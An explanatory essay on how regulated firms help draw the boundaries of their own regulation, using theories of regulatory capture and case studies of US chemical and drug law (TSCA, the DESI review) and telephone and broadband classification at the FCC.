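# When regulated firms draw the boundaries of their own regulation

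## What a regulatory boundary is and when it counts as captured

A regulatory boundary is the rule that determines which firms, products or activities a regulation covers. Every regulation needs one. Lawmakers must separate new substances from old ones when they regulate chemicals, and decide which banks count as large when they regulate banks. For advanced artificial intelligence, governments have set boundaries based on the computing power used to train a model, and the companies that train the models have set their own boundaries.

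Firms near a regulatory boundary often help draw it, especially incumbents, the firms already established in the market. Scholars call it regulatory capture when an industry deliberately and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Distinguishing a captured boundary from a sensible one takes care, because a sensible boundary also leaves some firms outside the regulation, and those firms welcome it just as much.

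### Boundaries, duties and five ways to draw a line

A boundary is separate from the duties inside it. Suppose a rule limits factories with 100 or more workers to ten kilograms of some pollutant a day. The ten-kilogram limit is a duty, and the 100-worker threshold is the boundary. An owner with 150 workers who gets the limit raised to twelve kilograms must still measure, report and admit inspectors. If she gets the threshold raised to 200 workers instead, none of these duties apply to her, and neither does any later tightening of the limit.

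Lawmakers and agencies draw boundaries with five main devices, several of which are exemptions, provisions that release something the regulation would otherwise cover.

- A grandfather clause exempts what was already on the market when the rule began. When the US government started to license interstate truckers in 1935, operators already on the road could claim a licence without proving that the public needed their service.
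- A legal category ties duties to a class, so that everything turns on the class into which a firm or product falls. In the 1990s and early 2000s two US bank regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind federally chartered lenders, as the Harvard scholars Carpenter and Moss recount in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). A lender's charter then settled which law it faced.
- A carve-out releases a named product or practice. US law lets companies sell dietary supplements without the approval that a drug needs.
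- Self-determination leaves the firm to decide whether, or how strictly, a rule applies to it. Companies that transport, treat or store hazardous waste in the United States must identify themselves as covered, an arrangement that the legal scholar Wagner mentions in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010).
- A scope threshold is a boundary set as a number. Some French labour rules bind only firms with at least fifty employees, one of the cases that the economist Kaplow cites in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017).

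### Why firms work on the line

The standard explanation comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, held that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on it.)

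His argument starts from the difference between buying and voting. A traveller who chooses a train over a plane decides on the day and pays one fare. A political decision must be made for everyone at the same time, including people with no interest in trains, so voters leave such decisions to representatives and learn little about most of the policies they choose. If a policy costs each voter only a small sum, finding out about it isn't worth the effort. The industry that wants the policy, meanwhile, can offer a party the votes and resources it needs. A legislator who turns down ten industries will face ten well-funded efforts to replace him, and he cannot count on the public to notice that he refused them.

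Invented figures show how unequal the incentives are. Suppose a new rule would cost a firm 20 million dollars a year, and its lawyers think a campaign has a 10 percent chance of moving the boundary so that the rule doesn't cover the firm. The campaign is worth 2 million dollars to the firm for every year the exemption would last, or 20 million over ten years before discounting. Suppose also that the rule would prevent 60 million dollars of harm a year, spread evenly over 20 million people. If the boundary moves, each person loses 3 dollars a year. Even a letter certain to defeat the campaign would be worth only 30 cents a year to its writer, because the campaign had only a 10 percent chance of succeeding. The public would lose three times what the firm would save, but no individual would lose enough to make reading the proposal worthwhile.

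The same arithmetic can work against industry. If the 20 million dollars is spread over 200 firms, the campaign is worth 10,000 dollars a year to each, and every firm would rather let the others pay for the lobbyist. Stigler knew of this free-rider problem and admitted that he had no satisfactory theory of it. He conjectured only that more concentrated industries can put more into a campaign.

Stigler also explained why industries seek rules instead of money. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers 5 billion dollars a year, though the industry would have been equally satisfied with 2.5 billion in cash. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining. A favour is worth more to those who receive it when newcomers can't share it, and a well-placed regulatory boundary excludes newcomers.

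Stigler's evidence gave his thesis only limited support. In one test of eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, he checked whether states licensed an occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in cities, and so presumably better organised. Nine of the 22 coefficients were statistically significant, all with the expected sign, but he himself called the results "not robust". The theory explains why a firm would try to move a regulatory boundary, but neither it nor the arithmetic above shows how often firms succeed.

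### When a generous line is the right one

Regulation costs money to obey and to enforce, and for some firms the cost exceeds the benefit. Under Kaplow's benchmark, a regulator should cover a firm only if the firm's contribution to welfare, its profits minus the harm it does to others, is higher with regulation than without. Compliance costs reduce the firm's profits, and Kaplow treats enforcement costs as a fee that the firm pays.

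If the firm's output stays the same either way, the benchmark reduces to a comparison of harm prevented with cost. Let each unit of output cause harm h_N without regulation and h_R with it, and let compliance cost a fixed sum K plus k per unit. Covering a firm that makes q units is then worthwhile when

(h_N − h_R) × q > K + k × q.

If regulation cuts the harm from 7 dollars a unit to 2, and compliance costs 2 million dollars plus 1 dollar a unit, the benefit equals the cost at 500,000 units. Below that, compliance costs more than the harm it prevents, so a regulator acting only in the public interest would exempt the firm. The exemption would not be capture, even though the firm's owners would welcome it.

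However, firms change their output in response to an exemption, and most of Kaplow's paper deals with the effects. With an exemption at 500,000 units, the most productive firms produce more than that and comply, a middle group produces exactly 500,000, and the least productive firms stay below the threshold and carry on as before. A firm in the middle might earn the same profit by complying at 600,000 units or by shrinking to 500,000 to escape regulation. If compliance cuts harm from $7 to $2 a unit, the firm does $1.2 million of harm by complying and $3.5 million by shrinking. If compliance cut harm only to $6 a unit, complying would do $3.6 million of harm, slightly more than shrinking.

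Two of the paper's results bear on arguments that firms make. First, high compliance costs do not by themselves justify a higher exemption. A firm that shrinks to escape the rule saves those costs but loses the profit on the output it gives up. For a firm that is indifferent between shrinking and complying, the two amounts are equal, so the saving is no net gain to society. Second, small firms can do far more than their share of harm, partly because they are exempt and partly because the exemption draws harmful activity toward them. Kaplow mentions small Chinese businesses that contributed so much to water pollution that the government decided to close them, and a study of US companies that stayed small to avoid stricter securities reporting.

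Exemptions that a regulator grants case by case have a similar defence. Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues find in *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation* that they can raise welfare, and perhaps even reduce pollution, by shifting clean-up toward firms that can do it cheaply. The result depends on the strong assumption that the regulator is unconstrained, fully informed and benevolent.

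### What a claim of capture has to prove

A rule that favours an industry is weak evidence of capture, though much of the older literature treated it as strong evidence. Stigler wrote that scholars should deduce a law's intended effects from its actual effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that anyone who looks for winners will find some, because every regulation redistributes income.

Carpenter and Moss set a higher bar. They define capture as the result or process by which regulation, in law or in application, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. From this they derive a standard of proof in three parts. Whoever alleges capture should provide:

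1. a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could overturn;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

In the invented case above, the claim that the rule prevents 60 million dollars of harm at a cost of 20 million is a defeasible account, because an opponent could refute it by showing that the harm is really 15 million. The second part of the test is met if the agency moves the line. The third part, showing that the firm caused the move, requires letters, drafts or records of meetings, along with some reason to think that the agency would have left the line alone without the firm's efforts. The firm's 20 million dollar cost is evidence only of a motive. Statistical studies that match rules to the wishes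 of industry also leave the cause unproven. As Carpenter argues in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his chapter in the book with Moss, such a match may reflect ordinary representation, or an issue on which the industry and the public agree.

Carpenter and Moss concede that a test this strict will miss some real cases. It is most likely to miss those in which the firms left few records. Even the best-known American example does not clearly pass. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, admitted no new trunk carriers between its creation in 1938 and the time Stigler wrote. Carpenter and Moss think this case probably comes closest to their standard, but they still find proof of the industry's role elusive.

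They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces the good a regulation does but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. A chemicals law with too broad an exemption may well be weakly captured, in which case repealing it would make things worse.

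### Capturing the statute, capturing the agency

An industry can win its boundary from the legislature or from the agency that applies the law. Lodge, reviewing the book in *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* (2014), notes that Carpenter uses different indicators of capture for the two. For agencies, Carpenter suggested in ProMarket, an online publication, that the public interest can be read from the statutes Congress has passed, so an agency is captured to the extent that industry has pulled its policy away from them. This test doesn't work when the industry got its exemption into the statute itself, because an agency that honours the exemption is following the law. One then needs some other account of the public interest, such as Kaplow's comparison of harm and cost.

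Exemptions written into statutes are hard to undo because later pressure on the agency can do little to override the text. They also have more democratic legitimacy than exemptions granted by an agency. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to meet their definition of capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can judge legislators in repeated elections.

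Agencies are also exposed through the facts they need. The regulator in Kaplow's model can see how much a firm produces but not how productive it is, and real regulators often depend on firms even to learn what compliance costs. Information capture is the influence an industry gains by supplying facts and analysis that its regulator relies on. Wagner, whose article deals mainly with the US Environmental Protection Agency, uses the term more narrowly, for the control a party gains by overloading a rulemaking with information that is expensive to process. US agencies must consider every comment they receive, and nothing limits a comment's length. Each technical objection that an agency fails to answer may lead to a lawsuit. As the file grows, groups with little money drop out, and officials hear from only one side, which is well informed.

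Much of this happens before the public sees a proposal. For one set of air-pollution rules, the agency logged an average of 153 contacts with industry at that stage and fewer than one with public interest groups. Wagner quotes a company official who described nine months spent writing a 300-page draft regulation, with supporting data, to give the agency before its own process had properly begun. Exemptions can enter at this point as one more technical detail. The legal scholar Steven Croley has objected that opponents will be quick to correct biased information. Wagner replies, in effect, that opponents have often stopped taking part when the rules are obscure and technical.

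Information capture in Wagner's sense can occur even when officials are determined to resist it, or when firms are not trying to manipulate anyone. Some of it therefore falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent. For example, a regulator may draw a boundary in the wrong place because all its figures came from the firms that the boundary would cover. The public is still worse off, but no one is to blame, and the remedy is to get figures from a second source.

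### Letting incumbents out, or shutting rivals in

Firms can gain from a boundary that is too narrow or too wide. A narrow boundary leaves them outside and spares them the cost of regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this kind of capture corrosive, and they believe that most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has been about it. A wide boundary brings in a firm's rivals, or imposes entry costs that an established firm can afford and a newcomer cannot. Stigler worried mainly about wide boundaries. One of his examples was the truck weight limits of the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

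Both worries also arise in AI policy. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) warns that laws written for a particular technology entrench the large companies that help to shape them. The 17 policy experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) mainly feared rules that were weak, skewed or missing. These problems need opposite remedies, because loosening a rule helps if it keeps new firms out but makes matters worse if firms have already weakened it.

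A grandfather clause can exempt incumbents from a test that every later entrant must pass. By 1944 American truckers had filed almost 90,000 applications under the grandfather provision of the 1935 licensing law, and about 21,000 carriers were operating. Over the next fifteen years newcomers filed about 43,000 more applications, but the number of carriers fell to about 16,000 even though truck freight grew enormously.

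## Exempting what is already on the market: old chemicals and old drugs

The *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976), the main US law on industrial chemicals, protected products, whereas the trucking clause of 1935 had protected firms. Makers of the roughly 62,000 substances already in commerce did not have to show that those substances were safe. By contrast, when Congress began in 1962 to require proof that drugs work, it applied the requirement to drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved on safety alone since 1938. The FDA then re-examined some 3,400 of them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the chemicals law, issued rules against five old chemicals in more than thirty years.

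### What the chemical industry asked for

President Nixon proposed a chemicals law in February 1971, but Congress took more than five years to pass one, and industry lobbied throughout. Dow Chemical argued in 1975 that the country needed no new law, and gave a House subcommittee a list of 27 existing statutes in support. The main obstacle was a plan to screen new chemicals before sale. In 1972 the Senate voted to require test results for nearly all of them at least 90 days before commercial production, while the House wanted screening only for substances that EPA had named in advance as likely dangers. Negotiators from the two chambers tried to settle this in 1973 and 1974. According to *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, a history published in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law in 1977, the House negotiators refused the Senate's wording under heavy pressure from industry lobbies.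 In 1975 some manufacturers complained about the cost of a new Senate draft, and its sponsors postponed it.

Most of the pressure on record up to 1975 was about new chemicals. In a paper from the Ford years, EPA likewise blamed the earlier failures mainly on the screening plan and on overlap with other laws. Neither chamber's plan in those years would have screened chemicals already in use, and even the legislators who wanted a strict law did not propose it. Congress itself extended EPA's regulatory powers to old chemicals while revising the President's bill. The grandfather clause plainly suited the industry, but by Carpenter and Moss's test it makes a weak case for capture.

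### What EPA had to prove

Under the Act a chemical was new if it did not appear on EPA's inventory of substances in commerce. The maker of anything on the inventory could go on selling it. Congress declared in the Act that manufacturers should be responsible for developing data about their chemicals, but the procedure gave most of the work to EPA. To restrict an old chemical that nobody had tested, the agency had to:

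1. find that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or that firms made it in substantial quantities and that people or the environment had substantial contact with it;
2. find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary;
3. order the tests through a formal rule, after hearing the makers and weighing the cost of the tests and the supply of laboratories and staff;
4. show, with the results in hand, that the chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk, taking account of the economic effects of restricting it;
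5. choose the least burdensome restriction that would deal with the risk;
6. defend all this in court with substantial evidence.

The first step was partly circular, because EPA often needed evidence of a risk before it could order the tests that would reveal one. Makers also had good reason not to test voluntarily, since EPA could do little about a chemical without data. In about three decades, EPA required tests of only about 200 of the old chemicals. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in 2009 that EPA had issued rules to control only five existing chemicals since 1976, and advised Congress to lower EPA's burden of proof.

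### The asbestos ruling

EPA chose asbestos as its test case because the mineral's dangers were well known. The agency announced its plans in 1979, compiled a 45,000-page record, and banned nearly all uses in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the ban.

*Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild 2023) describes the court's two main objections. EPA had compared a total ban only with no regulation, so it could not show that something milder, such as warning labels, would fail. It had also declined to quantify or put a dollar value on many of the health benefits, and the judges would not let unquantified benefits serve as a "trump card" against any cost. EPA never reissued the rule. It did not attempt another ban under that part of the Act before Congress rewrote it in 2016, and it issued its next asbestos ban in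 2024.

Rothschild finds from EPA's archives that the agency could have justified its asbestos ban on cost-benefit grounds with information it already had. Much of the agency's trouble came from the White House budget office, which argued that the workplace safety agency should handle asbestos instead. Many environmental groups and officials concluded that the statute was hopeless, reasoning that if a decade of work could not justify a ban on asbestos, nothing could. Nakayama (1992) had already disputed that conclusion in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, and Rothschild's findings support him.

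If she is right, the law was easier to use than EPA believed. But her account also shows how much the burden of proof matters. EPA's poor analysis left asbestos on sale because EPA carried that burden, whereas an equally poor analysis from the manufacturers would have taken asbestos off the market if they had carried it.

### The 2016 bargain and its first court test

By the 2010s the states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards. Companies often reformulated a product for the whole country to satisfy the strictest state, and the chemical industry pressed Republicans in Congress for federal rules that would override state ones. Democrats blamed cost-benefit analysis for the loss of the asbestos ban and wanted regulators to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. Each side got its main demand in the 2016 amendment. Rothschild thinks the Democrats made the wrong bargain,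 because regulators still need the same measurements of harm.

The amendment also requires EPA to review chemicals already in use and restrict those that pose an unreasonable risk. The original Act gave EPA no clear mandate to evaluate them, as Bergeson and Engler (2026) note in *TSCA Chemical Safety*. This is a look-back review, a scheduled re-examination of an exemption after it has taken effect, but EPA must still prove the risk. EPA's 2017 procedures for the review left out "legacy uses", in which a material remains in place but nobody still makes or sells it for that purpose. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that EPA should have included them, according to EPA's (2021) papers on its asbestos evaluation.

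The first court challenge to a rule under the new mandate concerned methylene chloride, a solvent common in paint strippers. EPA's 2024 rule prohibited 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and put strict controls on the other 13 (Jones, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, 2026). The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, was among the parties in the case (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule*, 2025). The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions, asked to help defend the rule, but the Fifth Circuit refused twice (Borst, *Court tosses union's bid to defend rule on deadly solvent*, 2024). In May 2025, after a change of president, EPA told the court that it would no longer defend two of its own positions (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025).

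On 15 September 2026 the court vacated both the rule and the finding of risk on which it was based. EPA had made one finding for the chemical as a whole, but the judges held that each use needs its own. They also found no substantial evidence for EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. Bergeson (2026) stresses in *The East Fork Decision* that the Act's substantial-evidence standard is stricter than the one for most agency rules. EPA may now have to prove risk separately for up to 53 uses of methylene chloride.

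Other courts have pushed EPA the other way. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit told the agency to reconsider its rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because it had not dealt adequately with exposure through waste and sewage sludge. The rule stays in force meanwhile, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* (2026). EPA is also revising several of the 2024 rules. The Senate has considered an overhaul of the Act, which more than 30 scientists and health advocates opposed in August 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Aidala's *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) calls this a sea change.

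### How the drug review worked

The 1962 amendments required FDA to judge whether the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 were effective. The agency did not have the staff for this, so it hired the National Academy of Sciences, whose panels of experts did most of their work between 1966 and 1969. The panels judged every claim on a drug's label separately. That meant tens of thousands of decisions, according to *Organized Collections*, the Academy's guide to its archives. FDA asked the makers for data to support their claims, reviewed the panels' reports and published its own findings.

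A drug that passed needed a new or supplementary approval, after which FDA treated it like any other. If FDA found that a drug lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, it offered the maker a chance to request a hearing, and could then withdraw the approval. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains that the finding also applied to products identical, related or similar to the drug. This mattered because many companies had copied approved drugs without seeking approval of their own. FDA estimated five such products for every approved one, or about 17,000 in all.

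FDA gave Congress the totals in 2016, in answers that Karst (2016) published in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. The review covered approximately 3,400 products labeled for more than 16,000 medical uses. By 1984 FDA had found about 2,225 of the products effective for at least one use. The other nearly 1,200 had either failed the review for every use or were still awaiting a decision.

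Public health groups sued FDA over its slowness, and in 1972 a federal judge ordered the agency to speed up. Manufacturers also sued, arguing that FDA owed them a full hearing before withdrawing a product. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court held that FDA could refuse a hearing to a manufacturer with no well-controlled studies to offer. Without that decision, each manufacturer of a failed drug could have forced a trial-like hearing by asking for one.

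Even so, the last cases have lasted half a century. FDA lets a drug stay on the market while its case is open, so a maker who expects to lose has a strong incentive to keep it open. In February 2016 the pending cases covered slightly fewer than 250 listed products, about 200 of them unapproved. FDA reached its final decision on one group of hormone combinations in May 2026, in a case with a 1976 docket number. Five entries remain on its list of open proceedings, including amphetamines and the stomach remedy Donnatal.

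The study did not cover drugs from before 1938. The 1938 law had its own grandfather clause, which exempted medicines already on sale as long as their labels kept the same claims.

### Why the drug review got further

The obvious explanation is that FDA had a funded review and drug makers had the burden of proof. Both laws use the phrase "substantial evidence", but with opposite effects. A chemical stayed on the market unless EPA had substantial evidence against it, whereas a drug lost its approval unless its maker had substantial evidence for it, which in drug law means well-controlled studies. FDA could also pay for outside panels, while supporters of the chemicals law complained in 1976 that it gave EPA too little funding and too little power.

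The 2016 amendment offers a rough check on this, since it ordered a review of old chemicals but left the burden of proof with EPA. A decade later, an appeals court has struck down the first rule to be challenged under the amendment, citing a lack of proof. That suggests a review achieves much less when the agency must prove its case. But the evidence is weak, because this is a single ruling on a rule that EPA had partly stopped defending.

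The number of chemicals also explains part of the difference. The academy's panels reviewed 3,400 drugs in about three years, and at that pace 62,000 chemicals would take about 55. Chemicals are also harder to judge. The panels had one question about each claim and could often use existing clinical evidence, while many chemicals had no data and dozens of uses. However, EPA did not need to start with all 62,000. In 1971 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, counted just over 9,000 synthetic organic compounds in commercial use in quantities above 1,000 pounds. At the panels' pace, reviewing those would have taken about eight years. The number of chemicals also doesn't explain the asbestos case, in which EPA spent ten years on one substance and lost.

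Thalidomide may deserve some of the credit for the stricter treatment of old drugs. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, and the scandal created the political pressure behind the 1962 amendments. That helps explain why Congress acted, but not why it required proof that old drugs worked, since thalidomide's problem was safety and FDA had never approved it. Chemicals had also caused scandals, and by 1976 PCBs, a class of industrial fluids, were so notorious that Congress restricted them in the Act itself.

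The effect of FDA's standing is harder to separate from that of the burden of proof. By 1962 the agency had been approving drugs for 24 years, so it had approvals to withdraw, and it could rely on the academy's prestige when making unpopular decisions. EPA opened only in 1970, had never licensed an industrial chemical and had to argue with the budget office over whether asbestos was its responsibility. But standing and scandal cannot explain why FDA's own review stopped at 1938, because the agency and the public mood were the same for a drug from 1937 as for one from 1939, while the law was different. This comparison favours the legal explanation, though pre-1938 drugs had also been in use for longer, which may have made a review seem less urgent.

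### The case for leaving old products alone

Defenders of grandfather clauses make three reasonable points: firms invested and customers came to depend on products under the old rules, testing costs money, and laboratories can test only so many substances at a time. Congress recognised the last point when it told EPA to consider the supply of facilities and staff.

For chemicals, the most persuasive of these arguments is that laboratories had limited capacity. Nobody could have tested 62,000 substances in 1977, and banning every untested one would have closed much of American manufacturing. But this justifies reviewing old products in stages, as FDA did, not exempting them indefinitely.

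Cost is a weaker argument for exempting existing chemicals than manufacturers suggested in 1975, because the Act let companies share the cost of testing. If one company tested a chemical, the maker of an equivalent one could ask EPA for an exemption from testing and pay part of the first company's bill. FDA similarly saved work by applying one finding to a whole family of copies. Kaplow's benchmark would still exempt chemicals whose likely harm is smaller than the cost of testing them, but a blanket exemption also exempts the most harmful ones. Rothschild cites estimates that asbestos kills more than 40,000 Americans a year. Many of those deaths result from exposure decades ago, so even a ban in 1976 would not have prevented them all.

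FDA met the argument from reliance by giving firms time. Their products stayed on sale during the review, and by 1984 about two-thirds had passed for at least one use, which confirmed that doctors and patients had been right to rely on those products. A permanent exemption would also have protected the rest, and patients would have kept paying for drugs that nobody had shown to work. FDA's mistake was to set no deadline, and Donnatal's makers have now had more than fifty years.

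## Deciding which category a service falls into: telephone and internet regulation

A firm can dispute or even write the description that determines a service's legal category, whereas anyone can check the date in a grandfather clause. In American telecommunications law, a company that sells a "telecommunications service" is a common carrier. It must charge just and reasonable rates, treat customers alike and let other networks connect to its own. If the service counts as an "information service" instead, the company escapes those duties, even when it sends the same data over the same wire.

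### AT&T defines the telephone network

For most of the twentieth century AT&T and its Bell companies ran most of the American telephone system. They set their terms in tariffs, which are schedules of prices and conditions that carriers file with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator. From 1911 the tariffs barred "foreign attachments", meaning anything the telephone company had not supplied. The Bell companies thought the ban applied even to a plastic cover on the directory in a phone booth, according to the online History of Computer Communications.

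The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone to keep people nearby from overhearing the caller. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921, but the Bell companies told sellers and customers that the tariffs forbade it. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. Seven years later the FCC sided with AT&T. It found no physical harm to the network, but held that muffled speech impaired the service.

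An appeals court set that decision aside in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). AT&T had conceded that callers could cup a hand around the mouthpiece, which muffled the voice at least as much as the Hush-a-Phone did. Judge Bazelon wrote that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". He added that the procedure seemed "inherently unfair", because AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission.

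AT&T revised its tariff but still banned devices that linked the telephone network to other systems. One such device, the Carterfone, held a telephone handset in a cradle and connected the caller to a two-way radio. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966, then sued AT&T under antitrust law. The court referred the dispute to the FCC. AT&T argued that a company responsible for the whole system needed absolute control of every part, and that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their equipment obsolete.

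The FCC rejected both arguments in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Commissioner Johnson, 1968). It reasoned that AT&T could protect the network by publishing technical standards, which suppliers would have to keep up with. The FCC struck down the ban because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones, and held that the ban had been unlawful from the start.

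AT&T's replacement tariffs let customers connect their own equipment if AT&T supplied whatever did the dialling and, for anything wired directly to the network, a protective device. An ordinary telephone dials, so customers still could not use their own. The Justice Department and ITT, which wanted to sell telephones, asked for an investigation, but the FCC let the tariffs take effect in January 1969 without formally approving them. In *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the FCC reasoned that the Carterfone ruling covered things attached to the telephone system, not replacements for parts of it. The telephone was part of the system because AT&T's tariff defined the service that way, so AT&T's own definition limited the scope of the ruling against it.

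Johnson dissented, comparing AT&T to an electricity company that claims a monopoly on toasters. He objected most to the FCC's plan to settle the remaining questions in informal meetings, where the telephone companies and their largest customers would be well represented but ordinary subscribers would not. Trade bodies for oil companies and retailers, which had joined the case on Carter's side, had already got what they needed, and both now asked the FCC to accept AT&T's new terms.

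The FCC and state regulators opened a joint inquiry in 1972 into the terms for connecting customers' equipment. In 1975, 19 years after Bazelon's ruling, the FCC issued a public technical standard, Part 68 of its rules. A contributor to the mailing list cctalk (2019) points out that customers had no right to plug their own devices directly into the network until then.

### From "basic" and "enhanced" to the 1996 Act

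Computers made services harder to classify, because a computer attached to a telephone line can both carry a message and alter it. In the 1960s the Bunker-Ramo company sold stock quotations to brokers over leased lines. When it planned to let brokers send each other messages too, the carriers objected that carrying messages was their business. Bunker-Ramo introduced a modified service in 1966, after a fight that History of Computer Communications describes as exhausting.

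In the first of the FCC's three Computer Inquiries, fifty-five corporations sent in thousands of pages, which the agency's staff had neither the time nor the expertise to digest. Wagner calls this situation information capture. The FCC responded in early 1968 by paying the Stanford Research Institute to analyze the submissions as a second source.

The second inquiry ended in 1980 with two categories. A "basic" service moves a customer's information from one place to another unchanged. An "enhanced" service uses a computer to change the information, add to it or let the customer interact with stored data. Computer companies wanted to avoid telephone regulation while keeping access to telephone lines. The FCC gave them both by leaving enhanced services unregulated and requiring any telephone company that sold them to offer the underlying transmission to competitors on the same terms.

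The *Telecommunications Act* (1996) contains nearly the same distinction under new names. It defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". An information service offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving" or otherwise using information by means of telecommunications. Broadband fits both definitions because the provider delivers a web page unaltered, but also lets the customer retrieve the page and performs supporting tasks such as looking up the site's address.

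### Reclassifying broadband

Between 2002 and 2024, the FCC made five main decisions on how to classify broadband. It also ruled that broadband over power lines (2006) and wireless broadband (2007) were information services.

| FCC decision | Category chosen | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, cable | Information | Upheld, 2005 |
| 2005, telephone lines | Information | Upheld, 2007 |
| 2015, all broadband | Telecommunications | Upheld, 2016 |
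| 2017, all broadband | Information | Upheld, 2019 |
| 2024, all broadband | Telecommunications | Struck down, 2025 |

In 2002, cable companies wanted the lighter category. Brand X, a small internet provider in California, wanted them treated as common carriers, which would have helped it gain access to their lines. Everyone agreed that cable broadband includes transmission, but they disagreed about whether a company is "offering" transmission when it sells it only as part of a package. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that it is, just as a pizzeria that brings pizzas to the door offers delivery. The majority in *Brand X* (2005) found the word ambiguous. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts then accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so the FCC's choice of the lighter category stood.

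Telephone companies wanted the same regulatory treatment as cable companies. A Verizon executive quoted in InternetNews' *Verizon to FCC* predicted that investment would grow if the FCC got broadband policy right, and that incumbents would otherwise leave the market. In 2005, the FCC agreed that the kind of wire should not determine how it regulated home broadband.

The next dispute was about net neutrality, the principle that a broadband provider should not block or slow particular websites. Websites such as Netflix favoured it because they depend on the providers' lines. The FCC first tried to impose net neutrality without changing the providers' category, but Comcast and then Verizon defeated it in court. The judges in the Verizon case held in 2014 that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers. Partly because of that ruling, the FCC made all broadband providers common carriers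 a year later, although this was the category they most wanted to avoid.

The providers' trade associations sued and lost. After Donald Trump took office, the FCC voted in December 2017 to restore the lighter category, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sued and also lost. Under President Biden, the FCC reversed itself again in 2024. The privacy group EPIC supported that decision partly because it expected common-carrier status to stop providers from selling customers' locations without consent, according to its *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025). The associations of wireless, cable and telephone companies challenged the 2024 order in a case known as *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*.

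Two months after the 2024 order, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* recounts, so judges now had to find the best reading of the statute themselves. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit held in *Wireless Internet Serv. Providers Ass'n v. FCC* (2025) that broadband providers offer only an information service, because they give customers the capability to retrieve and use information. Under that ruling, a new majority at the FCC can't move the boundary again unless Congress changes the law.

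### How Verizon got its exemption

The 1996 Act also lets a carrier keep its category and ask for relief from the duties that come with it. The FCC must "forbear" from applying a rule if the rule isn't needed to keep rates and practices reasonable or to protect consumers, and if forbearance would serve the public interest. If the FCC doesn't deny a carrier's petition within a year, or fifteen months with an extension, the petition "shall be deemed granted".

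A former Senate aide who worked on the bill defended this clause in the Technology Liberation Front's *Forbearance What Congress Intended* (2007). The FCC had taken decades to license mobile telephones and often missed Congress's deadlines. Without a default, the agency could ignore a petition, and the carrier would have no decision to appeal. The aide wrote that Congress meant to put the burden on the FCC's experts to show that a regulation was still necessary.

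On 20 December 2004, Verizon petitioned the FCC for relief from the common-carrier rules and the Computer Inquiry rules for "any broadband services offered by Verizon". The FCC extended the deadline to 19 March 2006, and Verizon amended its request twice in February, clarifying which services it meant, according to the FCC notice reprinted in Light Reading's *Verizon Gets FCC Relief* (2006).

One of the FCC's five seats was vacant. President Bush had nominated Robert McDowell, general counsel of CompTel, an association of Verizon's competitors, but senators were holding up his confirmation to bargain over other matters. The two Republican commissioners voted for a draft that would have granted part of the petition, and the two Democrats voted against it. The deadline passed on 19 March with no decision, so Verizon received everything it had asked for in its amended petition.

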